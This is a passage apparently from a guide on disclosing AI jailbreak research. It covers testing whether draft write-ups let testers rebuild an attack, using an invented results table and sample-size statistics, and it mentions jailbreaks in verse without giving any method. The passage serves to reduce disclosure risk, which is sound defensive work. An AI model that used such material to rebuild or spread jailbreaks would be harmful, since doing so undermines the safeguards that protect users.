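| What the testers received | Succeeded within 40 hours | Median time of those who succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Public literature only | 1 of 6 | 31 hours |
| The acceptable draft | 2 of 6 | 26 hours |
| The specific draft, without its program | 6 of 6 | 2 hours |

The specific draft clearly fails. The acceptable draft passes under the rule, but the difference between one success and two is almost no evidence about whether the draft helped. If three of those twelve testers would have succeeded whatever they read, there would be a 50% chance of at least two of them being in the group with the draft.

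A small test can show that a draft is dangerous, but it provides much weaker evidence that a draft is safe. If a share *p* of people could rebuild the attack, the chance that all *n* testers fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If six testers all fail, we can be 95 per cent confident only that *p* is below 39 per cent. With 20 testers, that limit falls to 14 per cent. In the earlier worked example, the class description and the working prompt were equally hazardous when 3.5 per cent of people could turn the description into a working prompt. Showing with the same confidence that the share was below 3.5 per cent would take 85 testers, all failing. Real attackers may also spend more than 40 hours, and only one of them has to share the result.

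If a draft fails, the testers' notes show which sentences to cut first. Some drafts will keep failing until the cuts leave nothing useful to defenders, as would probably happen with the jailbreaks in verse. Better wording can't solve that, so the researcher has to decide whether to wait for a class-level fix or publish only that the weakness exists.

The test is itself risky because every successful tester ends up with a working attack. The test in the invented example would also take up to 720 hours of skilled work, which only a severe finding could justify. For a less severe finding, a colleague who has not seen the template could spend an afternoon on the draft with an AI agent, and would probably notice if the reference list or the ablations revealed the method.
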